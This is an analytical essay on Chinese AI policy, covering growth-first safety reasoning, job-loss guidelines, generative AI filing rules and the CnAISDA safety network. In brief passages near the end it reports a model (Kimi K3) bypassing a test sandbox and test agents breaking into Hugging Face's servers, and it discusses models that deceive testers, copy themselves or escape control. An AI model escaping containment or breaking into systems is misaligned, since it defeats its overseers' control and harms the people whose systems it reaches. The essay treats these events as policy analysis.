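| 2017 AI plan | Core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan | 2030 |
| AI Plus | Over 70 percent penetration of agents and new smart devices | 2027 |
| AI Plus | Over 90 percent penetration | 2030 |
| 15th Five-Year Plan | Core digital industries at 12.5 percent of GDP, up from 10.5 percent in 2024 | 2030 |
| 15th Five-Year Plan | Research spending across the economy to grow by more than 7 percent a year | 2026–2030 |
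| 15th Five-Year Plan | Urban unemployment below 5.5 percent | 2026–2030 |

Most of these targets are for results. In AI Plus, the State Council promises fiscal support, government purchasing and "patient capital" but names no sum. None of the Five-Year Plan's twenty headline indicators is for AI spending, and the research target covers every field of science.

The planners also marked each indicator as either binding or "anticipatory", which is closer to a forecast. The indicators for GDP, research, digital industry and unemployment are all anticipatory. The two listed under security, for grain and energy capacity, are binding. AI safety has no indicator. It appears in a chapter on regulation, where the planners call for algorithm registration, security assessments and risk management throughout an AI system's life.

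### The argument, premise by premise

Chinese officials and scholars have made the case for tying safety to growth in many speeches and documents. Put together, it goes like this:

1. Growth and technological strength are the basis of national security.
2. Falling behind is therefore a danger in itself.
3. Unsafe products would destroy the trust that wide adoption needs.
4. So safety work should support deployment and not slow it.

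Xi told the Politburo in October 2018 that AI was a strategic lever for winning the initiative in global technological competition and a resource for raising productivity. *Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) traces this idea to Deng Xiaoping, who made science and technology the driver of his reforms after 1978. The economy has since grown roughly a hundredfold, and Bequelin thinks the memory of how science helped rescue China from foreign aggression and internal collapse still affects how the country sees AI.

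This premise is weak because it uses "security" in two senses. A rich country with its own chips is better able to withstand sanctions or military pressure, but that doesn't protect it from an accident with its own AI. The word *anquan* covers both senses, so a speaker can move from one to the other without anyone noticing. A defender could answer that wealth pays for laboratories and inspectors, and that AI can help prevent accidents. The State Council does want to use AI for workplace safety and disaster warnings. This answer is fair for mines and floods, but less convincing for a system that people can no longer control, since the extra wealth would come partly from making such systems more capable.

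The legal scholar Zhang Linghan titled an analysis of China's generative AI rules "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." Singer and Sheehan note that the phrase is common in Party circles. Xi made a similar point in April 2025, when he urged the Politburo to seize the opportunity in AI and win the advantage.

Americans who want to move fast say much the same about China. If both governments act on this argument, each will have less time for testing, and neither will be safer from an accident in the other's laboratories. Ren, who teaches international politics at Fudan University, replies that the Chinese government rejects zero-sum thinking, and he recommends cooperation as the best way to spread the technology. But Xi's talk of winning the advantage is hard to reconcile with that, and Ren doesn't explain how either country could slow down without fearing that the other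 would overtake it. Chinese officials have pushed back against calls for a slowdown. Technology and policy specialists there have been sceptical but not wholly dismissive, according to the summary of a Carnegie article by Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang.

**Trust and adoption.** Chinese writers usually assume that trust drives adoption more than they argue for it. The State Council says in AI Plus that applications should be "compliant, transparent, and trustworthy". Yao Xu, also at Fudan, comes closer to an argument when he warns that risks could spiral out of control if innovation gets ahead of governance, and that bad governance could stifle innovation. On this view, a company that takes safety seriously is also protecting its market.

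Trust gives companies a reason to fix common, visible faults, but much less reason to spend money on preventing rare catastrophes, because customers respond to the dangers they can see. They will stop using a chatbot that invents medical facts, but they have no way of knowing whether it could help someone make a pathogen. Chinese users don't seem to need much reassurance anyway. Shujing He, an analyst at the research firm Plenum, told Chan and Fu that most people in China seem positive, neutral or mildly interested. Industrial companies' use of AI grew about fivefold in a year, before many of the safety systems that officials have called for were in place.

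**Safety in support of deployment.** Yao wants regulators to build security in at the design stage, apply different levels of oversight to different uses, and monitor systems once they are running. Engineers in many industries work this way, and it often makes products safer and easier to sell. In AI Plus, the State Council also asks for better rules on trial and error in AI applications, including tolerance for failure. Such tolerance makes sense when failures are small. For example, a hospital that gets poor results from an AI assistant can switch it off and return to its old procedures.

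Some AI failures cannot be reversed. Nobody can recall a pathogen that has spread through a population, and operators who have lost control of an AI system may not be able to switch it off. These risks also grow as AI becomes more capable. An agent that can run a factory's software with little supervision probably has many of the skills it would need to break into other people's systems. If AI Plus succeeds, far more such agents will be at work by 2030. A regulator who tightens the rules only after problems appear could do well for years and then fail to prevent an irreversible disaster. This is the most serious objection to the argument because it applies even if the first three premises are true.

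Chinese officials and scientists don't deny that risk grows with capability. Xi and Zhou Bowen have both called for safety to keep pace with capability, but that leaves open what a developer should do when safety falls behind. Xi and the State Council also want emergency response, which helps only if there is still time to respond.

The formula could allow a firmer rule. For farmland, the planners set a red line that officials must strictly observe, even if a factory on the same land would earn more, because they decided that the country can't take chances with food. They could likewise name an AI capability that no company may develop without proof of adequate safeguards, but the Five-Year Plan's AI chapters contain no such limit.

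### When growth causes the harm

Unemployment is a difficult case for the formula that ties AI safety to economic growth. When a company replaces its translators with a reliable AI system, productivity rises and the translators lose their income. Better engineering wouldn't help them, because no accident or attack caused their loss.

Chan and Fu describe a programmer in Beijing, Fei Zhaojun, whose boss asked him whether AI could soon do coding jobs. Two weeks later the company laid him off along with about 160 colleagues. A translator in Chengdu told them that pay in his industry had fallen by more than half over several years. Urban unemployment is around 5 percent, but it is roughly three times that for people aged 16 to 24 who aren't students. Eswar Prasad, an economist at Cornell University, thinks AI will raise productivity but could severely disrupt employment and damage social stability.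 Xuenan Cao of San Francisco Bay University is more hopeful because automation could make up for some of the workers China will lose as its population ages, though that would help the economy in 2050 more than it would help workers who are now in mid-career.

The government's position changed during 2026. On January 27 the labour ministry promised a document on AI and jobs, which the South China Morning Post described as the central government's first systematic response to the problem. Officials said at the same press conference that urban unemployment had averaged 5.2 percent in 2025 (Li, 2026, *China drafts policies to buoy job market amid tech, trade shift*). That is only 0.3 points below the ceiling in the Five-Year Plan.

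In March, ministers mostly talked about new jobs. Wang Xiaoping, the labour minister, said China would "actively leverage" AI to create them, according to Gulf Times' *China pins hopes on society-wide AI push to add jobs*. Shujing He told the same outlet that adopting AI seemed to be a higher priority than preventing job losses. The Five-Year Plan includes a survey of AI's effects on employment and more support for people who have to change jobs.

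The State Council's employment plan for 2026 to 2030 followed in June. It calls for research into a system to monitor AI's effects on jobs and for an early-warning mechanism. The Next Web's *China’s new five-year plan makes tracking AI’s hit to jobs* points out that officials mostly promised to study and explore, and that they set no target for new urban jobs, although the previous plan had one. In July the labour ministry, the NDRC, MIIT and the National Data Administration called for faster work on assessing AI's impact on employment, Jiemian News reported. They also wanted to steer innovation resources towards projects likely to create jobs.

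The promised document came out on October 23. It has 18 tasks in six areas, and Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) lists among them training, social security for people without regular jobs, and changes to how income is distributed. Three of the measures bear directly on how companies use AI:

- Officials should promote AI first in jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill. In labour-intensive industries they should carefully manage the "scope, pace, and intensity" of its use, in the translation of Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026).
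- When officials review AI projects in fields with controlled market access, they should also assess the risk to employment if the impact could be large. A city's decision on driverless taxis would presumably qualify. In other fields, officials should make such assessments as circumstances allow.
- The government encourages companies to explore an "unemployment buffer period", in which they warn affected workers in advance and help them find other work. Zhang and Fan (2026), in *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses*, give this measure and the risk assessments top billing.

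The first of these measures departs from the idea that safety should never slow deployment. The State Council's General Office told officials that AI should spread more slowly than it could in some industries, to protect the people who work there. The same document also tells them to press ahead with AI Plus. The formula can therefore slow deployment, at least when the harm threatens social stability and officials can watch it develop. Officials have months or years to react to unemployment, but they might not have that long with an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI. A cautious policy on jobs is therefore weak evidence of how they would handle those risks.

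The economist Zhang Jie of Renmin University sees the guidelines as a defence against a sudden shock. He told Beijing Daily in November that the internet was valuable mainly for connecting people, while AI stands out for its ability to replace them. He thinks workers can retrain and move to other industries if change comes gradually. He sees no need to exaggerate fears of replacement, because the state can regulate the pace of AI and because tourism and other services will supply new jobs. His confidence depends on local officials slowing AI down when necessary, but they have a 70 percent target to meet for 2027, and the guidelines' instruction on labour-intensive industries includes no numerical target.

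The unemployment rate may also be a poor warning sign, because a laid-off programmer who starts delivering meals counts as employed. The Next Web cites a projection that about 320 million people, nearly half the workforce, will be in flexible employment in 2026.

The guidelines are weakest on employers' obligations. The buffer period is optional for companies, and under the assessment clause officials must arrange support for displaced workers but don't have to reject a harmful project. Workers who think a company has used AI as an excuse to dismiss them can already go to labour arbitration. ChinaTalk's *China on AI Job Loss* describes the online reaction to one such case. Many commenters thought most employees would never bring a claim, partly because a record of arbitration could hurt their chances of being hired again. They also complained that an employer who loses usually has to pay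 only the severance it already owed.

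## How the rules make room for industry

Optional duties like the buffer period in the job guidelines are common in Chinese AI policy. Officials call this approach "inclusive and prudent regulation" (包容审慎). Regulators let a new industry grow before they write detailed rules for it, tolerate some mistakes, and tighten the rules as problems appear. The CAC and six other agencies wrote the phrase into Article 3 of *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), the interim measures on generative AI that chatbot companies must follow. In the same sentence, they promised to sort services by type and risk, so that a poetry app doesn't have to meet the same requirements as a medical one.

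A regulator could cite this principle to support almost any rule, strict or lenient. The changes that officials made to the measures between April and July 2023 show more clearly what the principle means in practice.

### The draft and the final text

The CAC published its draft on April 11, 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT came out. In *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, Kawashima (2025) describes the draft as extremely control-oriented and the July text as an abrupt turn towards innovation. The table compares the clauses that became softer. It relies on Huang, Toner and colleagues' (2023) translation of the draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, and, for the final text, mostly on Sun and Zeng's comparison, *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*.

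| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Generative AI services for the public | The same, with an explicit exemption for organizations that don't serve the public in mainland China |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve its quality |
| Accuracy of output | Output must be "true and accurate" | Providers must work to make output more accurate and reliable |
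| Illegal output | Providers must prevent a repeat within three months, for example by retraining | Providers must stop it, remove it, correct the model and report the case, with no three-month deadline |
| Security assessment | Every public service, before launch | Only services that could shape public opinion or mobilize people |
| User identity | Providers must collect real names | No such duty |
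| Profiling of users | Banned | No ban |
| Penalties where no other law applies | Suspension or termination, plus a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Suspension, no fine |

The change to the training data rule mattered most to developers. Large models learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and no company can guarantee that all of it is true. Singer and Sheehan call the draft's standard effectively impossible to meet. Under the final text, a company that has made a serious effort can comply even if its model still produces false statements.

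In the English version on CYRILLA, a database of internet law, the final text requires providers to stop and remove illegal output and to fix the problem through measures such as retraining. Sun and Zeng mention only the duty to stop and remove it, which slightly overstates the softening. Dropping the fines was a smaller concession than it seems, since 100,000 yuan is about $14,000, a trivial sum for Baidu or Alibaba. Dropping real-name registration and the profiling ban mattered more, because both would have affected how companies attract users and make money from them. Cooley's *China Issues Measures on Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) lists both among the notable deletions.

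The drafters were much less flexible about politics. They dropped a ban on content that might upset the economic order, and narrowed "false information" to "false and harmful information". But they also banned content that endangers national security or harms the national image, and required users as well as providers to uphold "core socialist values". The CAC gained explicit power to have foreign services blocked if they broke the rules.

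Several factors made the officials more lenient. In the official Q&A on the measures, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, they cited Xi's instruction at a Politburo meeting to value the development of general AI, build an environment for innovation and guard against risks. The first two aims favour industry. A press report reproduced by Backer (2023) links the softer tone to the slow recovery after the pandemic and the end of the crackdown on technology companies. Sun and Zeng write that comments from research institutes close to MIIT and from companies such as Xiaomi and SenseTime also seem to have influenced the changes, along with those from the scholars and Baidu.

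The dates help a little in choosing between these explanations. The consultation closed on May 10, and Sun and Zeng say the CAC approved the final version internally on May 23. If the wording didn't change after that, the agency reversed itself within six weeks of publishing the draft. In that case, the record youth unemployment of June 2023 came too late to be a cause, although the economy was already weak. The speed also suggests the leadership's priorities mattered a good deal, because an agency with the CAC's standing would probably have resisted the companies for longer without a signal from above.

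### Releasing a chatbot today

A Chinese company that trains its own model can use it internally without registering it under the generative AI measures. According to Sun and Zeng, an expert opinion on the CAC's public WeChat account also supports companies supplying such technology to one another. The measures apply once a company uses its model to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. They also cover foreign companies that do this.

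A start-up needs a security assessment if its chatbot could influence public opinion or mobilize people. That wording comes from older internet rules, and it is unclear what it covers. Sun and Zeng report that eleven companies had completed their filings by early September 2023, but some may have filed voluntarily to avoid trouble later.

Such a company faces what the law firm Haldanes (2024) describes as a dual-track system, with one filing for certain kinds of algorithm and another for generative AI models. The CAC created the algorithm filing for recommendation systems, such as those that choose the next short video. The rules for these systems took effect in March 2022. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026) notes that they also forbid platforms from using customers' habits to charge them unfairly different prices. The CAC later adapted its algorithm registry for generative AI.

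A company that builds its product on someone else's filed model follows an easier process, registering the application with the local branch of the cyberspace regulator.

The test for the model filing follows GB/T 45654-2025, the national standard that took effect on November 1, 2025. According to the translation in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), these are its main pass marks:

| Test | Sample | Pass mark |
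|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | A random sample, before and after collection | No more than 5 percent illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, checked by hand | At least 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | At least 96 percent clean |
| Training data, checked by software | At least 10 percent of the data | At least 98 percent clean |
| The model's answers | Drawn from a bank of at least 2,000 questions | At least 90 percent free of the listed risks |

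The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern "core socialist values", from inciting subversion to spreading pornography, and nine are forms of discrimination. Twelve cover commercial wrongs, such as disclosing trade secrets, and violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services like medicine or finance. The question bank must have at least 50 questions for each "core socialist values" or discrimination risk, but only 20 for each of the others.

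The start-up also needs a library of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, updated every week, and two more question banks of at least 500 questions each. One contains questions the model must refuse, and the other contains questions it must answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. Without the second bank, a developer could pass by making a chatbot that refuses to discuss China at all.

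The 90 percent pass mark applies to the model's raw answers, which the company can filter before they reach users, so it is less lenient than it might seem for a system of censorship. Singer and Sheehan suggest that officials also tolerate some errors because a chatbot speaks to one user at a time, so a slip about Taiwan or Tiananmen doesn't spread like a viral post. They add that specialized CAC teams audit companies with a strong focus on politically sensitive questions, so a developer's own test results may be challenged.

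After release, the company must still watch for malicious inputs, inspect the model for back doors, and repeat its internal assessment after important updates. Users must be able to opt out of having their conversations used for training, ideally in four clicks or fewer. CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter requirements, because competition is fierce and companies release new models quickly.

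No binding rule in China requires a company to test a model for catastrophic risk before releasing it. An examiner could ask for bomb-making instructions under the headings for terrorism or national security, and a bad answer would count against the model. But that would test only one answer in one conversation, not how much the model could help a determined amateur over several weeks. None of the 31 risks involves a system that deceives its testers or copies itself. Companies that test for these dangers do so under industry pledges or with voluntary benchmarks, including one backed by MIIT.

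### Who has registered

The regulator had filed 748 generative AI services by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Annual filings rose from 64 in 2023 to 238 in 2024 and 446 in 2025. Another 435 applications had registered locally. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) lists 48 more services and 46 more applications for January and February 2026, and Digital Policy Alert lists a further 72 services and 49 applications for March and April. These additions brought China's totals to 868 filed services and 530 registered applications by the end of April 2026.

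The rising totals show that the test hasn't stopped hundreds of companies from entering the market. They can't prove that the test is easy, because they count only products that passed and don't show how many companies failed, gave up or changed their product to pass.

Local officials have also started to treat registration as an economic achievement. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) promotes the city's more than 200 registered models, 30 percent of the national total, alongside its user numbers and daily traffic. A city that competes to register the most models has a reason to help companies through the process. It may also have a reason to go easy on them, depending on how closely the CAC checks, since model filings are decided nationally.

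### The missing AI law

On May 31, 2023, while the CAC was still working on the generative AI measures, the State Council's General Office published a legislative plan that included preparing a draft AI law, according to Morrison Foerster's *China* (2023). That August, a group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a complete proposal for such a law, available in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). Sun and Zeng saw it as a likely precursor to the real law and noted that it wasn't limited to services for the public. In March 2024, seven specialists published a rival proposal, translated in CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2024).

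The government didn't follow. By July 2025, according to Singer and Sheehan, China had put off the general law and was changing its existing rules piece by piece. Three months later, the legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The article, which took effect on January 1, 2026, supports basic research, algorithms, training data and computing power before it mentions ethics, risk monitoring and supervision. The law scholar Zou Xuegeng approves of this balance in a newspaper article translated in Cowhig (2026), *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence*. He writes that the law neither treats AI simply as a risk to contain nor exempts it from regulation.

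Other bodies have been filling the gap. The CAC and its partners issued the measures on AI companions in April 2026. Xie, Ren and Zhou, of the law firm Han Kun, then judged that China's system of AI regulation had basically taken shape. The joint opinions of May 2026, the main text on AI agents, demand that developers detect and block improper behaviour and that users keep the final say. Such opinions guide officials and companies, but regulators generally need to cite a law or measure to punish someone. An agent offered to the public may also have to pass the chatbot test, which scores a model's answers and would reveal little about an agent's actions, such as what it does with a user's bank account.

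On September 7, 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued opinions on how judges should decide disputes involving AI. Zou's account focuses on face-swapping and voice cloning, which criminals use to impersonate people in fraud. These cases suit a court because a victim can sue and a judge can estimate the loss. Judges had been ruling on AI cases for some time without a dedicated law. Haldanes noted in 2024 that Chinese courts had already ruled on copyright in AI-generated works, although the cases didn't settle the question.

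Liability fits well with inclusive and prudent regulation. A company can launch without asking permission for every feature, but it must pay if someone gets hurt. This gives developers a reason to prevent common, foreseeable injuries. It is a much weaker restraint on catastrophic risk, because a company facing damages larger than its entire value would go bankrupt without paying them in full.

The AI law returned to the agenda in 2026. In March, the justice minister, He Rong, promised to speed up research on legislation for AI and other fields, Caixin reports. On July 31, the NDRC's spokesman, Jiang Yi, went further and said China would accelerate the legislative process itself. 信報's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業* quotes Jiang as hoping for a governance plan with Chinese characteristics. At the same press conference, Jiang said AI-related industries were growing by more than 30 percent and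 China's AI computing capacity was 2.8 times the level a year earlier. In October, Zhejiang University scholars published a proposal of their own.

### The press conference of November 3, 2026

Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director in the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, told reporters that several AI safety incidents had occurred around the world that year, according to Sina Finance's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026). Wang also said that a Chinese model had recently helped respond to an international emergency, but the report names neither the model nor the emergency.

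The plan supports both sides of the official formula. Beijing Daily's *国家发展改革委：加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that the government will speed up "basic and comprehensive" AI legislation, with further laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses. Safety standards and ethical rules are to cover an AI system's whole life cycle. If officials mean this literally, the standards will also apply to models that companies develop and test but do not offer to the public, which the generative AI measures exempt.

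Wang promised companies transition periods before new requirements apply, clearer enforcement standards, and help with compliance costs. Regulators will also review the rules periodically and change those that no longer fit. Government departments are to recognize one another's findings, so a company should not have to prove the same thing twice.

The government will also support regulatory sandboxes for different sectors. A sandbox is a supervised trial in which a company can test a product, often with some of the usual rules relaxed. Wang said each one needs procedures for applying, testing and leaving, plus a plan to limit any damage. ifeng's *中国正在给狂奔的人工智能装上“安全阀”* (2026) notes that the 15th Five-Year Plan had already called for sandboxes and for "trigger-based" regulation, in which officials step in when a certain condition is met.

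A regulatory sandbox is a sensible way to learn about a hospital assistant or a delivery robot, because a city can restrict the number of users and end the trial if it goes badly. It is less suitable for a model that might break out of its test environment, because the trial depends on keeping the model contained. The sandbox that Kimi K3 bypassed at Britain's AI Security Institute was a technical enclosure, not a regulatory trial, but a regulator running a trial of a powerful agent would need both to work.

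Wang also wants developers and operators to disclose safety risks promptly and report incidents and vulnerabilities on their own initiative. Officials will "promote" (推动) this behaviour, but Wang didn't say that companies must report or what would happen if they didn't. Providers must already report illegal output to the authorities under the 2023 measures, so Chinese regulators are currently firmer about banned content than about safety incidents such as a model escaping from a test.

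Wang gave no date for the AI law. The only time frame, the current five-year-plan period to 2030, applied to the whole programme. Caixin's report the next day gave no timetable either. The ifeng article describes the planned system as one of the most comprehensive in the world, which is premature for a law that nobody outside the government has seen. The phrase "speed up" is weak evidence that the law will come soon, because the State Council already had it on its list in 2023.

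### Can officials tighten the rules in time?

Critics of inclusive and prudent regulation can point out that it leaves the most dangerous risks to companies' judgment. Singer and Sheehan wrote in 2025 that many Chinese developers were relatively free to set their own policies on frontier safety, but that companies might become more reluctant to depart from the Party's unwritten expectations.

The exemption for internal use is the biggest gap. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were part of an OpenAI test and ran partly on an unreleased model. A Chinese laboratory running the same test wouldn't need to file anything under the generative AI measures, because it wouldn't be offering a service to the public. Other laws would apply once its agents had broken into someone's servers, but until then nobody outside the laboratory would necessarily know about the test.

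Defenders of the Chinese approach reply, reasonably, that the government can tighten the rules quickly when it needs to. China already has a registry, officials with years of experience questioning developers, and a test that companies must take before launching most important chatbots. A regulator could add a risk to the current list of 31. Companies already have to update their question banks every month, so new questions about pathogens or cyberattacks could be in use within weeks. The United States would have to set up most of this from scratch. The CAC has also moved quickly before, with a binding rule on generative AI about eight months after ChatGPT's release.

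The technical standard took much longer. TC260 published the document it is based on in February 2024 and a draft of the standard that May. The final version came out in April 2025 and took effect that November, 21 months after the first document. Developers could use the earlier document for guidance in the meantime. But frontier models change a great deal in 21 months, and the pass marks in the new standard are still about forbidden content.

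A test for catastrophic capabilities would also need a different design. If a chatbot answers one in ten political questions improperly, the developer can catch most of the bad answers with filters, and the rest do limited damage, but a model that gives useful help with a biological weapon in one conversation out of ten is extremely dangerous. Keyword libraries and 2,000 short questions can't show a regulator how much a model can do when a skilled person tries hard to misuse it. Finding that out takes biologists, security experts and a safe place to work. The registry gives officials a way to demand such tests and a deadline for doing so, but they would still have to build most of the tests themselves.

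The CAC tightened its control over content because it could see forbidden posts, and in 2023 the leadership loosened the rules because it could see a weak economy. But early signs of a dangerous capability are mostly visible to the people who train the model, who have commercial reasons not to disclose them. Regulation that tightens as problems appear therefore depends on companies reporting them early. Making incident reports compulsory would burden companies far less than a ban or a licence, and the CAC could do this through a measure of its own, without waiting for the AI law.

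## China's AI safety institute

Several governments have set up public institutes to test AI models for catastrophic capabilities, so that they don't have to rely entirely on what companies choose to report. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. China's declared counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), followed in February 2025. It is a network of eight existing institutions that mainly represents China in discussions with the foreign institutes. The network doesn't test models, although some of its members do.

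### The contest of 2024

Some Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic AI risks since the late 2010s. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, trace the idea of a Chinese institute to the AI summit at Bletchley Park in England, where the British and American governments announced their own institutes. A Chinese delegation attended, and afterwards a small group of well-connected experts wanted an organization that could deal with the new institutes as an equal.

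The idea of a Chinese AI safety institute came up in public in June 2024, at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). Several Chinese panellists said they would welcome one, in response to comments by Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who campaigns on AI risk. The following month, the Third Plenum called for an AI safety supervision system, which some observers took as a sign that the leadership might support an institute.

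Several groups then tried to claim the role. One launched in Shanghai in July, and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) followed in September, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025). Zeng Yi, who leads the Beijing institute, had already announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June. In a September speech at the United Nations, he showed a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" and presented it as roughly equivalent to a safety institute. A website with the same Chinese name existed by that month, but it listed no people or organizations. In late October and early November, experts in Beijing still said that China hadn't announced its institute.

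Foreign officials looking for a Chinese partner had many organizations to choose from. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, October 2024) searched public sources for government-linked bodies that did work similar to that of the British and American institutes. It recommended five: CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, BAAI, TC260 and Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. All except TC260, the standards committee, are now in CnAISDA, either directly or through their university.

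With a network of existing organizations, the government didn't have to choose one over the others. Canada, France and India had also divided the work among existing organizations, and France and India had announced their arrangements only weeks before China did. DigiChina suggests that China wasn't in the international network of AI safety institutes, which first met in November 2024, partly because it had no institute.

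CnAISDA debuted on February 11, 2025, at an official side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. More than 60 experts took part. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who chaired the event, introduced the network as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute, according to the organizers' report, *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). Tegmark argued that powerful AI systems should have to meet safety standards before release, as medicines do. Hu Guodong, who directs an AI evaluation laboratory at China's industry ministry, spoke mostly about what AI could do for farms, factories, shoppers and doctors.

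### Eight members

CnAISDA's website lists these institutions:

| Member | What it brings |
|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | The network's address and phone number, and most of its best-known experts |
| Peking University | Academic research, including a share in a Beijing laboratory for AI safety |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Model development, a testing platform and meetings with foreign scientists |
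| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Experience of building large models, plus the widely used OpenCompass testing platform |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Co-organizer of the Paris launch |
| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Zeng Yi's research on AI safety and ethics |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Policy advice, testing and standards for the industry ministry, MIIT |
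| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | Research and services for the same ministry and for industry |

CCID is a surprising inclusion. It coordinates more than twenty organizations, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association, and another part of it works with the arms industry. It had played only a small part in international discussions of AI policy. Singer and colleagues suggest that it might provide administrative support, as it seems to do for industry associations, or that it might argue for development to balance members whose main interest is safety.

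When CnAISDA presented safety commitments for Chinese companies in July 2025, CCID representatives helped release them, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome. This doesn't settle the question, because CCID could have been acting as a safety partner or as an industry body making sure that companies could accept the text.

The list also favours the growth side of the bureaucracy. MIIT has two of its institutes in the network, while the CAC has none.

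### The people behind it

Andrew Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He runs Tsinghua's College of AI and its Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences (IIIS), whose elite undergraduate class has produced the founders of several leading AI start-ups. Xi has publicly praised his scientific work. At WAIC in 2024, Yao compared advanced AI to a new species far stronger than humans, and said humanity would certainly not survive if it did nothing about the danger. In October 2023 he helped found the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which had brought Chinese and Western scientists together five times by 2026, according to IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

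Xue Lan has closer ties to the government. He advises the State Council, heads the Institute for AI International Governance and chaired the expert committee that wrote the 2021 ethical norms on keeping AI under human control. He and Yao helped write a 2024 article in *Science* that warned of an irreversible loss of control over autonomous AI.

Fu Ying, the network's most prominent spokesperson, doesn't appear on its website. She is a former vice minister of foreign affairs who now leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which has long held unofficial talks on AI and national security with American think tanks. The day after the Paris launch, she published an article in the South China Morning Post describing CnAISDA as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes. She conceded that few people saw much promise in scientific cooperation while geopolitical tensions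 lasted, but urged the major AI powers to work together on catastrophic risks. She also defended open-source AI against the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has warned that publishing very capable models could lead to catastrophe.

Zeng Yi had the most to lose from the creation of CnAISDA, a national network centred on Tsinghua. His Beijing-AISI is not a member, but his other employer, the Institute of Automation, is. CnAISDA lists him among its experts and also took the Chinese name from his UN slide.

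Zeng has kept building organizations of his own. In November 2025 he and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge launched an international research network on AI development and governance, according to Liu Chao Lab (2025), a research group at Beijing Normal University. The Institute of Automation also leads a Beijing city laboratory for AI safety and "superalignment", which means keeping AI that is more capable than people in line with human intentions. According to Liu Chao Lab's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established*, the laboratory is part of a wider city programme, the Collaborative Innovation Matrix for AI Safety Governance. Chinese institutions have continued to compete since the contest of 2024 produced a national network.

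### Safety first in English

The body's English name is the China AI *Safety and Development* Association, but its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means "China AI *Development and Safety* Research Network". The Chinese name follows the word order of the official formula, "coordinating development and security". Singer and colleagues think the founders may have reversed the order in English to emphasize safety to foreigners while keeping development first at home.

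The founders weren't very consistent about the English name. In the headline of their report on the Paris launch, the organizers wrote "China AI Development and Safety Association", but they put safety before development at the end of the same page. Fu called it a "Network" in her article. If the founders had carefully planned for two audiences, they would probably have agreed on the English name before the launch. They may also have chosen "Association" to avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

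The network's founding text is better evidence that the English and Chinese wording differs. In English, the members propose to "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humans. The Chinese version proposes only to give early warning (进行预警) of such systems, without mentioning thresholds. Developers can test whether a model has crossed a threshold, but a promise to give warning doesn't commit anyone to a specific one. The Chinese version does use other strong language, including references to "existential" risks and red lines.

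### Compared with the British institute

Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute, is the usual point of comparison. The figures for it below and most of the details about CnAISDA come from Singer and colleagues and date from 2025.

| | UK AI Security Institute | CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Government organization | Network of eight institutions, with no clear sign that it is a government office |
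| Staff | More than 100 full-time | No dedicated staff |
| Budget | £50 million a year (about $68 million) | No separate budget |
| Access to models | Tests models from leading companies, mostly by agreement with them | None of its own; members can test models that companies submit or publish |
| Power to test | Runs its own tests, but started without a legal power to demand models | Runs no tests and can't demand models |

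China's institute differs from its British and American counterparts much more in resources than in legal power. The British government didn't give its institute the right to demand companies' models, and the American institute also relied on agreements, which it signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. But both could assign teams of specialists once a company agreed.

Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so testers can examine them without anyone's permission. This removes much of the access problem for published models, but it doesn't help with models still in development or those a company keeps for its own use. China's generative AI measures don't cover models kept for internal use either.

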